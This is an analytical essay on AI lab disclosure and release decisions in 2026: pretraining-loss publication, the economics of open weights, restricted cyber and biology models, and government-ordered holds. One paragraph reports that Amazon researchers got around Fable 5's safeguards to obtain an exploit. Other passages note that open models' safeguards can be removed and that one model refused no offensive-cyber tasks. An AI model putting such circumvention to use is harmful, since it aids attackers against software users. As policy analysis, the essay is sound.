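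Mathematicians can check these results without knowing anything about the model. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs by then. The manuscripts are an unusually open contribution to mathematics, but a competitor who read all 722 would learn very little about how to build a model that can write them.

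The release also makes paper counts much harder to interpret. OpenAI published eleven times as many manuscripts in one day as Strauss and colleagues attributed to it over five years, so any count for 2026 that includes these manuscripts will show OpenAI publishing more than ever.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published something much closer to a trade secret. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well its models since GPT-3.5 do this on a sample of the company's own code that they did not see in training. The measure is the average loss,

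*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. Taking e to the power −*L* turns these into typical probabilities for the correct token: 37%, 40% and 47%.

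Labs usually guard their pretraining metrics closely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. In 2024, that information would have been useful to a rival deciding where to put its researchers.

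By November 2026 the information was mostly out of date, so there was less to lose by sharing it. The record leaves out the model sizes, training data and methods that produced the improvement. Outsiders can't check the figures because the test uses OpenAI's private code, and they can't compare them with another lab's score on different text.

OpenAI's stated motive is to get the leading labs to agree on limits to development, a motive that a simple comparison of hiring benefits and lost sales leaves out. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants the limits to be based partly on this measure and to hold until the labs can monitor their models better. A lab that wants its competitors to accept a common rule has a reason to publish the numbers the rule would depend on. If the other labs take up the idea, they may publish similar records, but as of early December none had.

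### Achievements and methods

The leading closed labs now tend to publish what their models achieve and withhold how they make them. Wan and colleagues found the same division across the industry. Companies usually disclosed tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but said least about training data, computing, and how people used the models and with what effects. Open-weight models are only a partial exception. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, yet they scored just 32 and 26, and disclosure of training data has fallen among open-weight models too.

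Even when labs publish their achievements, they often omit details a sceptic would want. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on. This matters because a model that has already seen the questions can do well without being very capable. The October mathematics release was better in this respect, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of where the model got the idea.

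Labs also differ in which achievements they disclose, and their ranking by openness can change within a year, so an old ranking can mislead forecasters. In the 2025 scores, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI disclosed, and more. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by late 2026 OpenAI and Google had released detailed data on how well AI performs real work inside their companies, but Anthropic had not released data of the same detail and quality.

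Forecasts about publication are therefore more reliable when they name the specific item to be published. The chance that OpenAI will state the parameter count of its next closed flagship model at release is probably below 5%, because it has kept such figures private since GPT-4 and gains little by disclosing them. The chance that it will publish a system card for the same model is probably above 90%. The chance that it will publish an updated record of pretraining loss within a year seems to be about 50%, because it has published such a record only once and its reason for doing so depends partly on whether other labs respond.

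## Why do some labs give away model weights, and why do some stop?

Between July and December 2026, Moonshot, Meta and Amazon each released the weights of a large model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private. Much of the difference comes from what else each company sells and how much it earns from its models.

### When a free model pays for itself

A company with a complement to sell, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, can profit from a model that it gives away. It should release the weights if

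*g* × *K* > *s* × *M*

*K* is the company's yearly profit from the complement, and *g* is the proportion by which free weights would raise it. *M* is its yearly profit from selling access to the model, and *s* is the share of that profit it would lose once other firms could run the model.

Suppose a chip maker earns a yearly profit of $50 billion from chips and $100 million from its models. If releasing the weights wiped out its model profit, it would still come out ahead if chip profit rose by more than 0.2%. Now suppose a lab earns $10 billion from models and $1 billion from a small cloud business, and expects to lose half its model profit by releasing the weights. Its cloud profit would have to grow to $6 billion for the lab to break even.

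Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, closely resembles the invented chip maker. It released open-weight models in 2025, and another family is coming, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. Nvidia also profits when other companies give models away. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one common set-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

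A free model can also reduce demand for chips if it needs fewer per answer. Investors may have feared this in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% within days of DeepSeek releasing R1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Nvidia gains only if use of models grows faster than the number of chips needed per answer falls.

Free models increase demand for every company's chips, so a smaller chip maker has to steer that demand towards its own products. Amazon seems to have had this in mind when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips to outside customers from late 2027. Amazon risked little, because until then it had mostly rented out computers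 for other companies' models, and a customer who switches from one of those models to Ergo on Amazon's cloud still pays Amazon.

Advertising is a weaker complement, because a firm that downloads Meta's weights to build an accounting tool doesn't show anyone Meta's advertisements. Meta gained in other ways, such as influence over the tools that developers use, and for years it had almost nothing to lose. Fortune (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company selling access. When *M* is close to zero, even a small gain justifies releasing the weights. But Meta now has model sales to protect, because in July 2026 it began charging for access to its models for the first time (*Meta Sparks A Price War*).

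For a firm that sells only models, *K* is zero and the inequality fails. Moonshot and DeepSeek are close to this. Such a firm can still benefit if free weights attract developers who later pay for its own service, but it must limit the sales it loses to companies that charge less to run the same model. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside seller charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

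Moonshot uses its licence to prevent this. A business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open in October, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, and Amazon did so for Ergo in December. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit.

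The size of the models protects sales too. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips. Most people who download K3 can't run it, so they have to buy access from Moonshot or from a company that has a deal with Moonshot. A large business can run K3 privately, but a cloud company can't legally build a big business reselling access to it without Moonshot's consent.

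Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data, which would help a competitor build a replacement. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases by September 2026, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Longpre and colleagues likewise found a decline in disclosed training data in their download figures.

### Do followers open and leaders close?

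A company whose model is behind has less to lose by giving away the weights, since customers who want the best model will buy from someone else anyway. Free weights may also hurt the leader by offering its customers a cheap alternative. This suggests that labs would release their weights when they are behind and keep them private once they lead.

Revenue figures give the hypothesis some support. Between May and September 2025, closed providers received 96% of customers' spending on models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight. The two figures cover different periods, and open models bring in little money partly because they are free to copy. Still, a follower that kept its weights private would have been competing for customers who mostly paid the leaders.

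OpenAI fits the hypothesis if we apply it to models rather than companies. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*. It trained them with techniques informed by stronger internal models, such as o3, whose weights it kept private. Google likewise releases the weights of its Gemma models and sells access to its closed Gemini models.

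But a company can be behind and still keep its weights closed, as Google did. In July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better than any available Google model at tasks such as creating software, according to Hindustan Times. Google also had a cloud business to promote, but it didn't release Gemini's weights. Perhaps Gemini earned too much to risk, or Google expected to catch up soon. A forecaster who looked only at the rankings would have wrongly predicted a release.

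Mistral, a French start-up, is weak evidence that labs release weights when they're behind. It does release weights, and its open models have been weaker than the best Chinese ones, but we haven't seen what it would do with a lead.

Meta is a better test because it has changed course twice. It offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it let anyone download Llama 2, as Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Independent tests showed Muse Spark closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is when the hypothesis predicts Meta would stop giving models away.

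La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* reports that Meta closed its best model when it was already behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's plan to sell access explains the change better than its rank among the labs does.

Meta then partly reversed the decision. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with a permissive licence, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, according to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. This version of 1.2 had extra safety training and came 71 days after the original. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models are still available only through its own service, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل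 المحلي* (2026).

Meta probably had several reasons for returning to open weights. According to the newsletter Technically, Llama's share of the new models that developers make by adapting existing ones fell from about 40% in late 2023 to about 10% by March 2026. Meta was therefore losing developers it had won by giving away weights. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and to have a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg published an essay with the August release asking Washington to make it easier for American open models to compete.

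There is therefore much better evidence that leading labs keep their weights closed than that trailing labs release theirs. None of these companies gave away the world's best model, but Google and Meta both kept models closed while they were behind.

### Why the Chinese labs kept releasing weights

Chinese labs continued to release the weights of leading models in 2026, although several delayed open releases that spring. In the last full week of April, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi released MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek released V4 Pro. These were the three leading open-weight models at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. In the autumn, it released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after it began selling access.

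Alibaba has been more selective. In 2025 it released Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. In August 2026 a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models. If that is right, Alibaba has begun to open its largest models too. This could be worthwhile for Alibaba because open models can increase demand for its cloud business.

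Moonshot and DeepSeek need a different explanation, and distrust of Chinese services may be part of it. An American company that won't send its data to a service in Beijing can still run an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. But Understanding AI found several organisations that could not use Chinese models at all because of branding or compliance.

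Chinese labs may also have too few chips to serve everyone who would pay. American export restrictions limit their access to advanced chips, and Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that access to the model was spotty in its first days. A lab that already turns customers away loses less when another company serves them. If Chinese labs get many more chips, this reason to release weights will weaken.

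Some leaders of these labs also favour openness on principle. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says the most advanced capabilities should be open to as many people as possible.

The Chinese government encourages labs to release model weights but doesn't require it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for support for open-source communities, but Alibaba still hadn't released the weights of Qwen3-Max that December. So government encouragement can't explain why one Chinese lab releases its best model and another doesn't.

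Releasing weights has attracted users. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, allowing one download per user per day. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of these downloads and American developers for 15.8%, with most of the rest going to individuals and international groups. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads.

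### How far behind are open-weight models?

If getting close to the frontier makes a lab stop releasing weights, the Chinese labs should have become more closed as they caught up. So far there is no sign that they have. Raschka measured how far each model was behind the closed models on the day its weights came out. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The lag roughly halved, and Moonshot still released the weights. Two months may still be too far behind for the hypothesis to apply.

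The three-month gap that Raschka reported for 3 December is the same 64 days plus the 29 days since the release. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and without one would reach 121 days on 31 December. Forecasters should therefore state whether they mean the gap on a fixed date or the gap at release.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The four-month gap was about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

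The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Moonshot later chose to be further behind by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and the released model solved 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

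Public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Mowshowitz likewise thought that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind. So a lab that ranks near the top may still be well behind in what customers will pay for, which would help explain why it keeps giving its weights away.

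### Do free models hurt the leaders?

Open models clearly haven't taken most of the leading labs' business, even though free weights should weaken a leader by giving its customers something cheaper. Two studies that Björkegren cites found that customers could use open-weight models for 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability. Closed providers still took nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's sales grew very quickly in 2026 despite the Chinese releases. Open models may still have kept the leaders' prices down.

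Björkegren studied how investors react to model releases. Andrews and Farboodi had found in 2025 that long-term US interest rates fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open-weight releases, bringing the sample to 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025, and tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all the releases together, the effect was roughly zero.

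The windows overlap a great deal. Each covers 31 trading days, so 47 of them cover 1,457, about twice the number of trading days in the period. A change that seems to follow one release may really belong to another. To separate them, Björkegren also estimated a regression, which in its simplest form is

Δ*y*ₜ = Σᵢ Σₛ αₛ 1[*t* = *t*ᵢ + *s*] + μ + εₜ

Δ*y*ₜ is the change in the yield on day *t*, and μ is its usual daily drift. The term in brackets equals 1 if day *t* is *s* days after release *i* (or before it, if *s* is negative) and 0 otherwise, so αₛ is the typical extra change *s* days from a release. Adding up the αₛ from day −15 onwards gives the total movement. Estimating the effects separately for open and closed releases gave the same pattern as the medians, with slightly larger movements.

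The difference didn't seem to depend on how good the model was, how far behind the frontier it was, or, among open models, whether a Chinese lab had made it. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more firms to borrow for their own computers. But the method assumes that labs choose release dates independently of anything else that moves bond yields. In some tests, the rise in yields around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend.

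Share prices are a more direct test of whether free weights hurt the leaders. Björkegren found hints that shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on. So a lab that gives away a model to damage a rival is acting on a plausible theory that has little evidence.

### What would make a company change course

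Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the future of these models depends more on economics than on ability. If so, forecasters should watch companies' finances and licences at least as closely as benchmark scores.

| Kind of company | Signs that it will release more | Signs that it will release less |
|---|---|---|
| Sells chips or cloud computing (Nvidia, Amazon) | It wins new chip or cloud customers who run its free models | Access to its own models becomes a large source of profit, or most users run its free models on rivals' chips |
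| Has another large business but also sells models (Meta, Google, Alibaba) | Its model sales disappoint, or developers move to a rival's free models | It reports fast-growing model sales, or its best model overtakes OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Sells mainly models and is behind (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral) | It has too few chips to serve its customers | It waits months rather than days to release weights, or tightens its licence |
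| Sells mainly models and leads (OpenAI, Anthropic) | A free rival matches an older model that no longer sells well | It already keeps its best weights private, so the sign to watch for is an end to smaller open releases |

The prospectus for Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing should show how much the company earns from selling access and whether it regards resale by other companies as a serious risk. Moonshot released the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of starting to sell access, so there is perhaps an 85% chance that it will release the weights of its next flagship within 90 days of launch. If the prospectus shows large profits from model access and Moonshot no longer gives a date for the weights at launch, 50% would be more reasonable.

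For Meta, the wording of the question matters more. The chance that it will release at least one new open-weight model in 2027 is probably above 90%, but the chance that it will release the weights of its strongest model before it has a stronger one is closer to 15%. The second estimate should rise if Meta's accounts show that few customers are paying for access.

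## When do danger and government pressure restrict a release?

Labs also limit releases because they think a model is dangerous, or because a government tells them to. Most of these limits have been short. Nearly all the restricted 2026 models covered here had a comparable version on general sale within about two months, often on the same day.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent text about a page long. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company kept the weights, training code and dataset private because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model themselves.

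In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model, with its weights and code, on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

Outside researchers tested the models between stages. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had also scored each version's credibility out of ten, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it was hardly more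 convincing than the 774-million version, which was already public.

OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It seems to have based its decision on how much harm the last stage would add, rather than on the total harm GPT-2 could do.

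AI researchers disagreed about whether OpenAI had been prudent or had staged a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported that summer. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced such disagreements to a few underlying beliefs. People differed over whether misuse was a bigger risk than leaving control of AI to a few wealthy groups, and whether withholding a model achieves anything if someone else will soon build it. They also differed over how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive, which affects whether it is worth practising on harmless ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for release decisions, partly so that labs could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

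Many machine-learning researchers in 2019 were open to some restraint. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2. Of the 524 people who answered, 59% supported a review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The response rate was 17%, and people who cared about AI ethics may have been more likely to reply. Still, researchers seem to have minded secrecy about methods much more than secrecy about weights, and the leading labs now practise both.

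### The restricted models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix them before other developers had equally capable models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers outside tests by AISI, describes the model as an improvement on earlier leading models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

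Members of a programme called Project Glasswing got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

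A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.4 model that refused fewer security requests and could do some extra work, such as analysing a program without its source code. OpenAI limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded it on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the new model as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than more capable. In the company's example, GPT-5.5 by default refuses to write an attack on a known flaw, but it will write one for a verified defender to use in testing. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the attack on a live system.

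OpenAI also restricted a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which it launched on 16 April for approved companies in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have controls against misuse, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, which anyone could use, on six of the eleven tasks in one biology set, so its advantage was uneven. In September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, but not to the general public.

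In Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, expected Mythos to be the first of a series. Her forecast was good, but most of the later restricted models came with a public version.

### How long the restrictions last

Anthropic released such a pair on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards for general use. When its classifiers (small AI systems that screen requests) detect a dangerous request, they pass it to an older, weaker model instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

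| Restricted model | Restricted from | Comparable model on general release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | The same model, with weights, on 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, on 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April 2026 | GPT-5.4, already available | None |
| GPT-Rosalind | 16 April 2026 | None by 11 September, when OpenAI widened access | At least 148 days |
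| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, about two weeks earlier | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, the same day | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June 2026 | The same model on 9 July | About two weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, the same day | None |

These lags depend on what counts as comparable. Anyone can now buy most of Mythos's abilities in Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But Anthropic still offers the full cybersecurity and biology abilities only to vetted organisations, 242 days after it announced Mythos Preview. A forecasting question therefore has to say whether a version with safeguards counts as a release. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to the other cases, because OpenAI eventually published its weights and no lab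 has done that for any of the 2026 models in the table.

Companies' own statements can be a bad guide to timing. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Fable 5 went on sale seven days later. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff to double the team working on those safeguards, but it disclosed this only afterwards.

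Anthropic now has a routine for releasing such pairs, so its next Mythos model has perhaps a 90% chance of getting a public counterpart within 90 days. The chance that Anthropic will offer the full cybersecurity abilities to anyone who pays in that period is probably below 5%. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI will lift the restriction on GPT-Rosalind, because a better general model could make it obsolete first.

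### What the US government has done

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 directing agencies to set up a voluntary testing programme. As part of this, the government asked companies to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power instead. It acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The government barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

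Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every lab. It then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could write the same exploit. If so, the order did little to keep that particular ability from attackers.

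On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). It cleared Fable 5 four days later, and the public regained access on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them.

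In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after what Altman described as "many changes" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

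OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but its main rival had just lost its best model overnight, which must have made refusing hard. So forecasters should give little weight to the word "voluntary".

Both holds lasted between two and three weeks. They happened within a month of each other and under the same officials, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be. Anthropic's treatment may also be unusual, since the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk. If the government publicly asks another American lab to hold back a model, a general release within 60 days still seems likely, perhaps 75%. The remaining 25% mostly reflects the chance that officials consider the model much more dangerous than GPT-5.6.

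The White House has since tried to make the arrangement more formal. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

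Those commitments don't give the government a veto over releases, but an auditor's warning could give officials a reason to ask for a delay. The list of companies includes Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights. It doesn't include any Chinese lab or Amazon, which released Ergo's weights two days before the White House announced the deadlines.

The newest dispute is about research results rather than models. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's summary of the story. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*,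 published on 5 December, announced no pause. The labs said that they had restricted access to the findings, that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument seems strong for cryptography, where an attack may be a short piece of mathematics that another team can find independently. Pausing would also delay the search for replacements. The NSA's request makes more sense if the labs are far ahead of everyone else, but outsiders can't judge that while the findings are secret.

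### Releases that nobody can undo

Releasing a model by mistake can be more harmful if its weights are open, because the lab can't take them back. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 for every customer on the evening it received the order. If it had published the weights, neither Anthropic nor the government could have done so.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that users can remove an open model's safeguards or train it further to add dangerous abilities. If the developer finds a flaw and releases a fix, people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. The paper accepts that open release had done more good than harm until then, but expects this to change for some very capable models. It suggests alternatives such as staged release and special access for researchers.

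A simple model shows when being able to withdraw a release matters. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a model proves dangerous, and that it then does net harm worth *c* a month. The lab needs *t* months to notice and withdraw it, and someone else will release comparable open weights after *T* months. Keeping the weights private then avoids an expected harm of

*q* × *c* × (*T* − *t*)

as long as *T* is greater than *t*. A lab that cares only about the public should publish the weights if the extra benefits of openness are worth more than this. With a 10% chance of danger, harm of $200 million a month and one month to notice, the figure is $100 million if rivals are six months away and $20 million if they are two months away. (These numbers are invented.)

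AISI and Epoch AI both estimate that open-weight models lagged by at least four months in cybersecurity. Critics of restriction often think *T* is small, and Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made it impossible to keep strong cyber abilities away from malicious users. But a few months matter if defenders can use them. Anthropic says the hard part is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that models find, so the value of the delay depends on how fast that work goes.

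Evidence is also growing that *c* is not trivial. Epoch AI used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

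The irreversibility of an open-weight release also has benefits. The businesses that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have kept running an open-weight model. Supporters of open weights also like that no single company controls who uses them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research.

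### Caution or self-interest?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say scrutiny of these models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replies that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because a release can't be undone. OpenAI says it supports open models within a national framework, but hasn't explained how this would work.

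Both sides can be right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also help the companies that ask for it. We can learn more about motives from what the labs do with their own models.

Refusing to sell access to a model loses a lab money, whereas keeping the weights private usually protects its sales, so the limits on Mythos Preview are better evidence of genuine concern about danger than the absence of downloadable weights. The limits are not conclusive evidence, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also good publicity, and Mythos Preview may have been expensive to run. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens for it, compared with $10 for Fable 5 two months later.

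A lab that is worried about attacks should give defenders access first, even those that compete with it or can't pay much. Project Glasswing fits this fairly well. It included Google, which makes rival models, and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups. But it also included some very large potential customers, so a purely commercial programme might have looked partly similar.

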